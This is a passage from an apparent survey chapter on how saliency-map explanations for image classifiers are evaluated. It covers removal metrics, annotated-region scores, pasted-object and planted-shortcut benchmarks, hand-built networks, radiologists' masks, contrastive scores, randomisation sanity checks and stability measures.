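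A better test of AHA uses a metric it was not trained on. In their appendix, Schinagl and colleagues score four methods with ROAD on the same 5,000 images they use for one of their deletion and insertion comparisons. Higher is better in both score columns of the table. TIS and ViT-CX make maps by removing or masking patches of the image, and for each image, MDA searches for the map with the best deletion and insertion scores.

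| Method | Optimises deletion and insertion | Insertion minus deletion | ROAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-CX | no | .486 | .463 |
| TIS | no | .565 | .543 |
| MDA | yes | .624 | .498 |
| AHA, without refinement | yes | .716 | .555 |

AHA beats TIS by .151 on the deletion and insertion scores it was trained on, but by only .012 on ROAD. MDA also beats TIS on the scores it optimises, but does worse than TIS on ROAD. So most of the advantage from optimising deletion and insertion disappears under a moderately different removal test. Even ROAD is hardly independent of those scores, because it also removes pixels in order of rank and measures the same output.

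AHA has some support from outside the removal tests. Schinagl and colleagues retrained a classifier on ImageNet with a small white circle added to every training picture of sunglasses, and it came to classify every sunglasses picture with a circle correctly. They then applied an AHA network trained on the original classifier. Its first maps marked the usual features of the object and missed the circle, but over up to five refinement steps, the maps in their published examples shifted to the circle. Because they had added the circle themselves, they knew that optimising deletion and insertion had led to the true cause in these examples.

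## Comparing the map with a known answer

Schinagl and colleagues added a white circle to every training picture of sunglasses, so they knew in advance what the maps should highlight. Many metrics likewise compare the map with a region marked in advance. The meaning of the score depends on how sure we can be that the model uses that region. We have good reason to believe it does if the network's weights were set by hand, but little reason if a person only outlined the object.

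### Four scores for a box or a mask

Let $A$ be the marked region and $M(p)$ the map's score at pixel $p$. The pointing game is the share of $N$ images in which the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the region:

$$\text{PG} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_p M_i(p) \in A_i\Big]$$

The pointing game uses only the map's highest-scoring pixel. The energy-based pointing game measures the share of the whole map's positive score that lies inside the known region $A$. Two other scores first threshold the map to get a salient area $B$. Intersection over union (IoU) divides the area shared by $A$ and $B$ by the total area they cover. Li and colleagues introduced IoSR, the share of $B$ that lies inside $A$, and set the threshold at half the map's maximum.

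$$\text{Energy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in A} M(p)}{\sum_{p} M(p)}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|B \cap A|}{|B \cup A|}, \qquad \text{IoSR} = \frac{|B \cap A|}{|B|}$$

Suppose a picture is divided into 100 cells and a dog fills 20 of them. In a narrow map, five cells on the muzzle score 1 and the other 95 score 0.1. In a broad map, 40 cells, including the whole dog, score about 1 and the other 60 score 0. The broad map's highest score is on the dog.

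| Map | Pointing game | Energy | IoU | IoSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | hit | .45 | .25 | 1.00 |
| Broad | hit | .50 | .50 | .50 |

If the classifier recognises the dog by its muzzle, the narrow map is better, yet its IoU is half that of the broad map. Li and colleagues point out that a good map need not cover the entire object. IoSR avoids this problem, but a map with a single salient pixel gets a perfect score if that pixel is on the dog.

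Real maps show the same disagreement. *Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) scored six methods on eight annotated datasets. Integrated Gradients had the highest mean IoU of the six (0.344) but the lowest pointing game score (0.214) when the model was a ResNet-18 that classified people in photographs by gender. On baggage X-rays, Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the inspectors' box 70% of the time, but its mean IoU was only 0.124. Li and colleagues also found that RISE scored well on the pointing game but worst on IoSR.

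These scores take very little compute, since each needs only one map per image, but the annotations take a lot of work to produce. For three of its eight datasets, *Saliency-Bench* uses the object's outline in place of a human explanation.

### Was it the model or the map?

As we saw with boxes, a low score on any of these four metrics may be caused by either the classifier or the saliency method. We have to know which is at fault to decide whether to replace the classifier or only the saliency method.

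Li and colleagues are more confident about high scores, which they take as a sign that both the model and the method work. That seems too generous, because a method that always highlights the large object in the middle of the picture would score well even if the classifier used only snow.

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) measured how far a model can depart from human reasoning. They trained a language model to answer multiple-choice questions about a passage, and it answered 65.7% correctly. When they replaced the questions with empty text, the model gave the same answer as before in 64.0% of cases. With four options, chance alone would give closer to a quarter. A faithful map for this model might therefore often give the question little weight, even though a human annotator would surely mark it as essential. Ju and colleagues conclude that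 nobody should use human annotations to score saliency methods.

This is right if the aim is faithfulness and nothing else is known about the model. But a tester can often learn more by changing the image. If a classifier still recognises the object on a plain background and fails when the object is removed, a mask around the object is a reasonable answer to compare the map with.

### Objects pasted into scenes

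Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, made this check part of a benchmark. They cut out objects of ten classes, such as dogs and backpacks, and pasted them into photographs of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. They made 1,000 images for each of the 100 combinations, then trained one network, $f_o$, to name the object and another, $f_s$, to name the scene.

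Without the pasted object, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 9.7%, which is no better than guessing. The scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. The object must therefore matter far more to the object network than to the scene network, but we still don't know how much it matters to either. Yang and Kim test only this difference in importance.

Let $g(f, x)$ be the average map score over the object's pixels in image $x$, after scaling each map to run from 0 to 1. Let $G(f)$ be the average of $g$ over the images that the network classifies correctly. The model contrast score is

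$$\text{MCS} = G(f_o) - G(f_s)$$

and a higher value is better. Looking at the scene network alone would not be enough, because a map of zeros would then look perfect.

The input dependence rate uses only the scene network. It compares an image $x$ with the same scene before pasting, $x'$. The object hides scenery that the network could have used, so the region should score lower when the object is there:

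$$\text{IDR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathbb{1}\big[g(f_s, x) < g(f_s, x')\big]$$

Random maps score about 50%, and higher is better. Li and colleagues use the same name for the share of images where the comparison gives the wrong result, so in their paper lower is better. Anyone comparing the two papers has to invert one set of scores.

Grad-CAM had the highest contrast score of the saliency methods. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient had the two best input dependence rates, but the plain gradient's contrast score was low. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the edges of the dog whether or not the network relied on the dog.

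Yang and Kim also varied how useful the object was. They trained ten scene networks, adding dogs to every picture of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. Removing the dog cut accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78% when only that class had dogs, but only from 95% to 93% when every class had them. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog followed this trend closely, while those of the other saliency methods changed much less.

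### Why Grad-CAM came first and then last

Li and colleagues thought that ten objects and ten scenes were too few, so they enlarged the benchmark. They used an object detector to remove unrecognisable cut-outs and scenes that already contained objects. This left 53 objects and 100 scenes, with 2,646,328 images for training and 378,830 for evaluation. They excluded occlusion and RISE because both would have taken too long on so many images.

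The results for ResNet50 are below. Contrastive Excitation Backpropagation (CEBP) sends a signal backwards through the network's positive weights and subtracts the map for "not this class".

| | Plain gradient | Guided Backprop. | Integrated Gradients | Grad-CAM | CEBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object's score, object network | .090 | .050 | .076 | .754 | .293 |
| Object's score, scene network | .019 | .027 | .029 | .261 | .025 |
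| Contrast score | .071 | .024 | .046 | **.492** | .268 |
| Normalised contrast score | .310 | .301 | .285 | .205 | **.653** |

Grad-CAM leads on the contrast score largely because its maps have broad areas of high values, so subtracting one score from another gives a large result. But even for the scene network, where the object was irrelevant, it gave the object a score of 0.261, about nine times as much as the next highest method. With Grad-CAM, the object's score was 2.9 times higher for the object network than for the scene network, compared with 4.7 times higher with the plain gradient and 11.7 times higher with CEBP.

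The normalised version, which Li and colleagues call the model contrast ratio, turns the object's score into a share of the whole map and then subtracts. This penalises coarse maps like Grad-CAM's. Grad-CAM came last on ResNet50, where its map has 7 × 7 cells and much of the highlight spills over the edge of the object. On VGG16, where the map has 14 × 14 cells, it came second of the five with 0.693. Its last place on ResNet50 therefore has a lot to do with grid size and should not be taken as evidence that Grad-CAM highlights the wrong part of the picture.

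CEBP doesn't settle the matter either. It had the best normalised contrast score on both networks and the worst input dependence rate.

### Mosaics for a network that already exists

Pasting objects requires new networks. A test that avoids this puts four photographs in a 2 × 2 grid and computes the map for one class. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) use two photographs of the target class and two of other classes. They build on a metric by Arias-Duart and colleagues, which is the share of the map's positive score that falls on the target photographs. A map spread evenly over the grid would get one half.

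The test assumes that the evidence for a class is mainly in the photographs of that class. This assumption would fail for the wolf classifier, because a picture of a ski slope in the grid contains plenty of evidence for "wolf". Fresz and colleagues describe a stricter version by Rao and colleagues, who gave the network a separate output for each quarter of the grid. The other three quarters then cannot affect that output, so any score they receive on the map is an error.

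### Planting a shortcut

A pasted object that always goes with one class is only a temptation. The network may ignore it and use the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, make this objection to Yang and Kim, although the accuracy drops for the bamboo forests do show that the network used the dog to some extent. Zhou and colleagues wanted a guarantee, and got one by spoiling the labels:

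1. Take pictures of two classes. Keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise.
2. Plant a mark, such as a watermark, on the pictures that now have the positive label.
3. Train a network on the result. Without the mark, its expected accuracy cannot exceed $\max(r, 1-r)$, so a network that clearly does better must be using the mark.
4. Measure the share of the map's total absolute score that falls where the mark can appear.

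With $r = 0.5$, the labels are assigned at random, and the mark is the only part of the picture that helps predict them. A network that ignored the mark would have less than a one in $10^{40}$ chance of reaching 95% accuracy on 200 test pictures.

For a picture without a watermark, the right answer includes the empty spot where the watermark would be. A network can legitimately predict "negative" because that spot is empty, and a map that highlights it is then correct.

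Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to separate similar bird species, using five kinds of mark: a watermark, blur, pixel noise, and changes of brightness and hue. They kept the 70% that passed 95% accuracy and tested plain gradients, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values like those in the $\min(x_1, x_2)$ example. A correct map would put nearly all of its score in the marked region. SHAP did best, with 69% of its score in marked regions, which covered 40% of the picture on average, so a random map would have got 40%.

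The maps showed a watermark more reliably than they showed its absence. For most combinations of method and mark, the share of saliency in the region did not clearly grow during training, even though rising accuracy meant the network was relying on the mark more. Most methods also did not improve when the mark was easier to see. SHAP did improve on watermarks, but this helps little when an engineer is looking for faults that nobody has noticed.

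Text gave a worse result. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The model reached over 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received only 8.6% of the model's attention weights, which some researchers read as a saliency map.

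### Visible marks and the need for a control

A planted mark is usually conspicuous, so a method that highlights anything conspicuous will find it. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a translucent watermark on photographs of cats and dogs. The watermark was on 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs in one training set, on half of each in a second, and on none in a third.

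The networks from the first set had learned the shortcut. Their AUROC, the chance that the network rates a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture, fell from 0.92 on similar data to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with either animal. If saliency methods reveal what a network has learned, they should highlight the watermark much more for these networks than for the others.

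Clark and colleagues tested five saliency methods, including Integrated Gradients, and found that the maps depended little on whether a watermark had been linked to the class in training. That link explained at most 3% of the variation in the score of the watermark's area, while the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained more than 45%. The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarks, and looked much like the output of an edge detector.

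Some of this highlighting may be faithful. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on watermarked pictures, so the watermark was affecting their output. A network trained on the balanced set may need to detect the watermark to discount it, just as the linear model in the ROAR example used noise features to cancel noise. Clark and colleagues ask whether a feature is informative about the label, which is a stricter test than faithfulness. Still, someone looking for shortcuts could infer almost nothing from a highlighted watermark about whether the network had learned a shortcut.

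A planted-mark test therefore needs a second network, trained on a task where the mark is no help. The test scores a saliency method only on the difference between the two networks' maps, which is the principle behind the model contrast score.

### Networks with hand-set weights

Even a carefully built dataset leaves some doubt about how a trained network uses it. Domeniconi and colleagues pasted circles, squares and triangles, some very small, onto crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* picture books. The background has no connection with the class, so a map that highlights it is wrong. It is less certain which parts of the shape a map should highlight, because a network can tell a square from a circle by its corners alone.

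Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AttributionLab*, show that a network can ignore features that the designed answer counts as important. They trained a network on pictures in which objects at the centre and at the edge both carried the label. It reached 100% accuracy using only the objects at the edge. A saliency map that correctly left out the centre would have lost points when compared with the designed answer, which included both.

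Their solution was to write the network themselves. Its task is to name the most common colour in a picture of coloured patches on a dark grey background. For a target colour $(R, G, B)$, a small group of units computes

$$C(r,g,b) = \max\big(0,\; I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) - 2\big)$$

where $I_R(r)$ is 1 if the pixel's red value equals $R$ and 0 otherwise, and likewise for green and blue. The sum reaches 3 only when all three match, so $C$ is 1 for the target colour and 0 for everything else. Later layers count the matching pixels. Every patch pixel therefore matters, and all pixels of one colour matter equally. Pixels of the target colour count in favour of the class and pixels of the other patch colours count against it.

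*AttributionLab* scores each map by precision, the share of the map's total score that falls on relevant pixels, and recall, the share of the relevant pixels' importance that the map captures. It combines the two in an $F_1$ score, their harmonic mean, with 0.5 as the passing mark.

| Method | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, occlusion | replacement value equal to the true background | black |
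| LIME | superpixels from the segmentation model SAM | superpixels from the Felzenszwalb algorithm |
| DeepSHAP | ignoring the sign of the score | separating evidence for and against |
| Grad-CAM | evidence in favour, against a blurred answer | not designed to show evidence against |

The background colour was (20, 20, 20) on a scale that runs to 255, which most people would have trouble telling from black. But with a black baseline, the factor $(I_i - I'_i)$ in Integrated Gradients is no longer zero for background pixels, so they can receive a score. Integrated Gradients passed or failed depending on the baseline, which many users leave at its default.

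The hand-built network also allows a direct check on the removal tests. *AttributionLab* ranked saliency methods by how well they matched the true answer, then by insertion and by deletion. The rank correlation with the first ranking was 0.42 for insertion and 0.61 for deletion. Zhang and colleagues then added units that disturb the count whenever a pixel has an unfamiliar colour, to imitate how a trained network behaves on strange pictures. The correlations fell to 0.02 for insertion and 0.47 for deletion, so in this network unfamiliar replacement values were enough to make the insertion ranking almost unrelated to how well the methods matched the true answer.

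Newer benchmarks follow the same principle. *XAI-Units* (2025) pairs each artificial data table with a handcrafted, perfectly accurate model. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) criticises earlier benchmarks for tabular data because many define the right answer without reference to the model.

### From built data to ordinary photographs

Building the colour counter by hand makes the correct answer certain, but the resulting network is unlike any classifier in use. *AttributionLab* covers convolutional networks but no transformers, and its 17-layer network performs a task that nobody would train a network to do.

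Yang and Kim concede that a method that does well on pasted objects may still be wrong on real photographs, but they argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. *AttributionLab* makes the logical point that one failure disproves the claim that a method is faithful for every network of that type, but a pass does not prove it.

Rankings are the least likely result to carry over. Li and colleagues found that Grad-CAM's input dependence rate was worse relative to the plain gradient's on their enlarged benchmark than on the original. They also saw rankings change when they trained the same type of network with different settings. If a ranking changes when the set of pasted objects is enlarged, there is little reason to expect it to hold for holiday photos or X-rays.

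We can more safely expect a failure to recur on other networks when we know its cause. Integrated Gradients depends on its baseline because the baseline is part of its formula, and *AttributionLab* shows that changing the baseline on an ordinary ImageNet network moves the highlights to different objects. The most practical suggestion for somebody choosing a method comes from Zhou and colleagues, who propose planting a known feature in one's own data, training a network that has to use it, and checking whether the method finds it.

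### Radiologists' masks

Medical researchers mostly use human annotations, made by experts instead of lay annotators. CheXlocalize, a chest X-ray benchmark, is the most thorough example because it measures how well other radiologists do the same task.

Two radiologists drew the reference masks for ten findings, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung, on a test set of 668 X-rays from 500 patients. Three other radiologists drew their own masks for comparison and marked the most representative point of each finding. Their scores were compared with those of seven saliency methods: Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Eigen-CAM, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation and occlusion. The metrics were mean IoU and hit rate, another name for the pointing game.

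All seven methods did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet121 network was generally the best combination, and its shortfall was as follows:

| | Mean IoU | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Average over ten findings | 24.0% below radiologists | 29.4% below |
| Lung lesions | 76.2% below | 65.9% below |
| Findings where Grad-CAM did significantly better | 2 | 0 |

Grad-CAM did worst on findings that were small or had complicated outlines. This is consistent with its coarse grid, which had to be stretched to cover images about 2,000 pixels wide.

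The radiologists' mean IoU never exceeded 0.72, so even experts normally score well below 1. They can agree on where a finding is but draw its edge differently, which is a good reason to report the hit rate as well.

The benchmark doesn't solve the older problem of telling a bad model from a bad map. The network detected tubes, pacemakers and other devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but Grad-CAM's peak landed on the device only 35.5% of the time. The network may have relied on something else in the X-rays of patients with devices, or Grad-CAM may be too coarse for a thin tube. The benchmark does establish that a doctor should not treat the highlighted area as the location of the disease.

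*MedicalPatchNet*, from 2026, reuses the masks to compare its own maps with other saliency methods on the same ten findings. In breast imaging, the 2026 review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography* cites a benchmark in which Grad-CAM scored 0.41 on the pointing game. Of the 14 studies the review covers, five judged their explanations only by whether they looked plausible, and none measured the effect on the people reading the images.

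### Why a husky, and why not a shih-tzu?

So far each picture has had one right answer, but Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that the right answer depends on the question. They sort questions by reference frame and granularity. "Why a husky?" and "Why a husky and not a shih-tzu?" differ in reference frame, because the first is about a single class and the second contrasts two. "Why a husky?" and "Why a dog?" differ in granularity, because a husky is a more specific class than a dog.

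A small example makes the point exact. Suppose a classifier adds up evidence. A dog's muzzle adds 3 to the husky score and 3 to the shih-tzu score, while blue eyes add 2 to the husky score only. If these are the only two breeds, the correct maps are:

| Question | Quantity to explain | Muzzle | Blue eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why a husky? | husky | 3 | 2 |
| Why a husky and not a shih-tzu? | husky − shih-tzu | 0 | 2 |
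| Why a dog? | husky + shih-tzu | 6 | 2 |

The muzzle is the strongest evidence for "husky" but doesn't help distinguish the two breeds. Scoring against a box around the dog would count all three maps as correct answers to any of the questions, while scoring against a mask on the muzzle would count the correct contrastive map as wrong.

Elisha and colleagues therefore propose four scores based on masking. They black out the fraction $\alpha$ of pixels with the highest values in the map, from 10% to 90% in steps of 10%, and take the area under the resulting curve. Let $x_\alpha$ be the masked image and $\Delta_k = f_k(x) - f_k(x_\alpha)$ the drop in the probability of class $k$. A bar denotes an average over a group of classes. The predicted class is $A$, and its closest rival in the same group $\mathcal{G}_A$ is $B$.

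| Score | Question | Area under |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | Why $A$ and not $B$? | $f_A(x_\alpha) - f_B(x_\alpha)$ |
| CGC | Why $A$ and not the rest of its group? | $\tfrac12\big(\Delta_A - \bar\Delta_{\text{rest of } \mathcal{G}_A}\big)$ |
| PGS | Why this group? | $\bar\Delta_{\mathcal{G}_A}$ |
| CGS | Why this group and not group $\mathcal{G}_B$? | $\tfrac12\big(\bar\Delta_{\mathcal{G}_A} - \bar\Delta_{\mathcal{G}_B}\big)$ |

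Higher is better for all four scores. CCS uses the map of pixels that favour $B$ over $A$, so masking those pixels should leave $A$ well ahead of $B$. Because the scores black out pixels, the objections to deletion also apply to them, though Elisha and colleagues report the same trends when using blur and noise instead.

The argument that different questions need different maps is stronger than the experimental evidence for these four scores. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, the five methods ranked in the same order on all four, from Iterated Integrated Attributions (IIA) and Grad-CAM at the top to Integrated Gradients at the bottom. Ordinary deletion gave nearly the same order. Elisha and colleagues adapted each method to each question before scoring it, for instance by applying Grad-CAM to the difference between two class scores. This comparison is fair, but it doesn't measure how badly an ordinary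 husky map does on the contrastive question.

Three of the four authors also helped to develop IIA, the winning method. When IIA came only third on CDROP, an older contrastive metric, they took this as a sign that CDROP was flawed. They also give independent reasons to doubt CDROP, including its dependence on how many pixels in a map are zero. But a low rank for a favoured method is weak evidence against a metric unless we already know which map is correct.

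## Checking that a map changes when it should and not otherwise

We know some things about how a saliency map should behave even when nobody knows the correct map. If someone scrambles the network's weights, the map should change, because it describes that network. The map for "wolf" should differ from the map for "teapot". If a change to a photograph is too small to affect the network's output, the map should stay nearly the same. Testing these three properties doesn't require boxes, masks or removing pixels.

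### Scrambling the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) introduced two randomisation tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down, and recomputed the map after each step until every layer was random. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others trained. In the second test, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of the false labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the true labels. If a map of a CT scan stayed the same when the network was trained on randomly assigned diagnoses, the map could not be explaining how scans relate to diagnoses.

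| Method | After scrambling the weights | After shuffling the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | changes | changes |
| Grad-CAM | changes | changes, and becomes more disconnected |
| Integrated Gradients | signs change, shapes remain | signs change, shapes remain |
| Guided Backpropagation | almost no change | changes, but still marks most of the digit |

The version of Grad-CAM sharpened by Guided Backpropagation also failed. Integrated Gradients had a mixed result. The outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of layers were given random weights, and the rank correlation between the old and new maps stayed high for absolute values but fell to about zero for signed values. This happens because the factor $(I_i - I'_i)$ in its formula multiplies the gradients by the picture, which shows through even when the gradients are random.

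Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on how the tester compares the maps. One measure was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the brightness, contrast and pattern of two images patch by patch. On the ImageNet network, the SSIM between Grad-CAM's maps from before and after scrambling was about as high as it was for the two methods that failed.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

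Sometimes a correct map should stay largely the same after the network's weights are randomized. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture. If an untrained network responds to the ink at all, a correct map would highlight the digit for both the trained and the untrained network.

Yona and Greenfeld therefore built tasks in which the correct map for a trained network differs from the correct map for an untrained one. In one task, they put two ImageNet photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted just the espresso for the trained network and both images for an untrained one. The plain gradient did the same, so they see no reason in these tests to prefer either method. However, they compared the maps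 by eye. Passing a test on pairs of photographs is also little help for a single photograph, where Guided Backpropagation may give almost the same map whatever the network has learned.

A method can also do well just by being noisy. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show this from the formula for SSIM between two patches $A$ and $B$:

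$$\text{SSIM}(A, B) = \frac{2\,m_A m_B + c}{m_A^2 + m_B^2 + c} \cdot \frac{2\,\text{cov}(A, B) + c'}{v_A + v_B + c'}$$

Here $m$ is a patch's mean, $v$ its variance, $\text{cov}$ the covariance of the two patches, and $c$ and $c'$ are small constants. If the two maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero, and so is the second fraction. The similarity is then close to its minimum, which counts as an excellent result. Gradients in deep networks look much like noise, which may partly explain why the plain gradient does well.

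Scrambling the top layers also leaves more of the network intact than one might expect. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of plain lake, the higher layers cannot use it, so a faithful map should give the lake a low score both before and after scrambling. Regions that strongly activate the last intact layer also tend to stay important. Binder and colleagues proved that if the activations in one region are at least ten times those in another of the same size, random weights have at most about a 3% chance of making the weaker region contribute more to a unit's positive output. In a ResNet, some connections skip over layers, so signals can bypass a scrambled layer. When Binder and colleagues scrambled one layer of a ResNet-34, the class scores remained strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should hardly have changed.

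This is a good argument against ranking methods by how much their maps change when only some layers are random. It is a weaker defence of Guided Backpropagation, whose maps barely changed even when every layer was random.

Binder and colleagues also found that Guided Backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on a removal test, which replaced the 30 highest-scoring patches of an image with blurred copies. This result may not show faithfulness, because blurring destroys the most detail at edges, and a map that marks edges might therefore do well without reflecting the network.

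They recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no test of whether the weights affect the map. Recent work has mostly become more cautious. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the test as a complementary diagnostic and reports that maps from the SplitLRP method had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals after the last three layers of a VGG16 were randomised. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' criticism.

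Even whether a map passes the scrambling test can depend on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), maps from the paper's own model before and after full scrambling had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure. But the rank correlation between patches was negative, and the top 10% of patches overlapped by only 0.109, about chance level. Cosine similarity is a poor measure here because any two smooth maps with no negative values will score high on it. Appearance is unreliable too. The maps in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) look like edge drawings, yet their correlation with the maps from a fully scrambled network was only 0.278.

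A newer version of the test avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI*, used it on satellite images. It measures the entropy $\xi$ of the scores in each map, which is high when they are spread over many different values, and computes the relative increase after scrambling:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{map of random network}) - \xi(\text{map of trained network})}{\xi(\text{map of trained network})}$$

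A higher value is better in the entropy version of the test, which wrongly assumes that a random network should always have a more disordered map. *Playing the network backward* found that LIME gave a completely flat map for a fully scrambled ResNet-50, because the network's output no longer depended on the picture. This map was correct, and the paper counts it as having zero similarity to the original, so LIME passes. But a flat map has zero entropy, so LIME would get −1 on the entropy version, the worst possible score.

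### The most and the least likely class

Class sensitivity tests whether the map changes when the network stays the same and the class to explain changes. Li and colleagues computed one map for the class with the highest score, $c_{\max}$, and one for the class with the lowest, $c_{\min}$, and took the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between them:

$$\text{CS} = \rho\big(M_{c_{\max}}, M_{c_{\min}}\big)$$

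A good method should score near zero or below. Guided Backpropagation averaged 0.99 across two datasets and two networks. For one photograph, its maps for "cat", the most likely class, and "bed", the least likely, were almost identical.

Li and colleagues attribute this to its resemblance to an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes of brightness and uses no network at all. A tiny network studied by Adebayo and colleagues shows how a map can come to resemble one. The network slides a 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a grey picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. Let $a_p$ be 1 if the filter's result at pixel $p$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Away from the border, the gradient at $p$ is

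$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p} = \sum_{u} w_u \, a_{p+u}$$

where $u$ runs over the nine positions in the filter.

Inside a uniform area, the values of $a$ around each pixel are the same, so every pixel gets the same gradient. At an edge, the pattern of ones and zeros changes, and so does the gradient. Edges therefore appear in the map even if the filter is random.

In a deep network, the plain gradient contains positive and negative signals that cancel differently for each class. Guided Backpropagation discards the negative signals at every layer. The remaining signal probably depends mostly on which units the picture activated, and those are the same whether the class being explained is "cat" or "bed".

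The test is easy because the least likely class usually has nothing in common with the picture. Comparing two plausible classes would be a harder test, but some similarity between their maps would be correct, since a husky and a shih-tzu, for example, both have a muzzle. Klotz and colleagues raise a similar problem with a version that compares the predicted class with some other class. If both classes depend on a third one present in the image, their maps can be similar for a good reason.

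RISE scored −0.239 and occlusion −0.099, because their maps for the two classes highlighted complementary regions. A negative score is not necessarily better than zero, though. If hiding the cat lowers the probability of "cat", the probabilities of other classes have to rise, which may be enough to produce the negative correlation. Li and colleagues treat class sensitivity only as a necessary condition. Random scores drawn separately for each class would pass, because their correlation would be about zero.

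### Stability under small changes

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined the most common measure of stability. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the map when the image moves by at most a distance $r$:

$$\text{SENS}_{\max} = \max_{\|\delta\| \le r} \big\| M(f, I + \delta) - M(f, I) \big\|$$

A lower value is better. In practice, the tester adds many random disturbances $\delta$ to the input and records the largest change in the map. This sampling can miss the worst case and so underestimate the true value. A related measure, the local Lipschitz estimate, divides each change in the map by the size of the disturbance that caused it.

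Maximum sensitivity also depends on the scale of the map. Halving every score in a map halves its sensitivity without changing what it highlights, so maps need a common scale for a fair comparison.

Li and colleagues measured maximum sensitivity at $r = 0.2$ on 50 random images. The table shows their averages next to class sensitivity.

| Method | Class sensitivity | Maximum sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
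| Plain gradient | .461 | .168 |
| Integrated Gradients | .516 | .116 |
| Guided Backpropagation | .990 | .041 |
| CEBP | .226 | .021 |
| Occlusion | −.099 | .014 |
| Grad-CAM | .013 | .013 |
| RISE | −.239 | .002 |

RISE already averages over many masked copies of the image, so a little extra noise changes its maps very little.

The ranking changed when Li and colleagues increased the radius. RISE and occlusion were the most stable for small disturbances, but as the disturbances grew, CEBP and RISE became the most stable. The experiment used only five images, too few to settle which method is best at any given radius, but it is a good reason not to trust a stability ranking reported without a radius. Li and colleagues advise testing within the range of disturbances expected in real use. The kind of noise also matters. Klotz and colleagues note that radar images naturally contain speckle,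 which multiplies the signal, while noise in other satellite images is mostly additive.

### How a useless map can pass

A constant map gives every pixel the same score. Its maximum sensitivity is exactly zero, the best possible, although it contains no information about the network or the picture. Yeh and colleagues call this solution vacuous. Other useless maps pass the other tests:

| Map | Changes with the weights | Changes with the class | Stable under small changes |
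|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | no | no | yes |
| Fresh random noise each time | yes | yes | no |
| Edge detector | no | no | mostly |

Each of these fails at least one test, so running all three would catch them. But it is easy to design a useless map that passes all three. For example, a program could use the network's weights and the class name to pick a random pattern and ignore the photograph, so the map would be the same for a husky and a bowl of soup. The pattern would change if the weights were scrambled or the class were changed, and it would stay the same if noise were added to the photograph, as the tests require.

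These tests can therefore rule a method out, but they can't establish that its maps are faithful. Sarpong and Commey likewise point out that a method can pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' randomisation tests and still be uninformative for the task.

### Balancing consistency and sensitivity

The requirements for stability and for change can conflict. Averaging the maps of many noisy copies of an image gives a more stable map, but with enough averaging the map would hardly respond to anything.

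A moderate amount can improve both stability and faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues measured faithfulness by subtracting a random change $d$ from the image and comparing the drop in output that the map predicts with the actual drop:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_d\Big[\big(d^{\top} M - (f(I) - f(I - d))\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower values are better. In most of their experiments, averaging over nearby images lowered both this error and the maximum sensitivity. Grad-CAM and RISE also did well in both columns of Li and colleagues' table, so the conflict isn't inevitable.

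In *COSE*, a 2023 workshop paper, Daroya, Sun and Maji combined the two demands in one score. They changed images in ways the networks had seen in training, such as flipping, rotating, blurring and brightening. If the prediction stayed the same, the map should too, after undoing any flip or rotation. Consistency is the average SSIM between the two maps in these cases. If the prediction changed, the map should change, and sensitivity is the average of 1 − SSIM. The sensitivity score also includes comparisons between the finished network and versions saved earlier in its training, which they consider more realistic than networks with scrambled weights.

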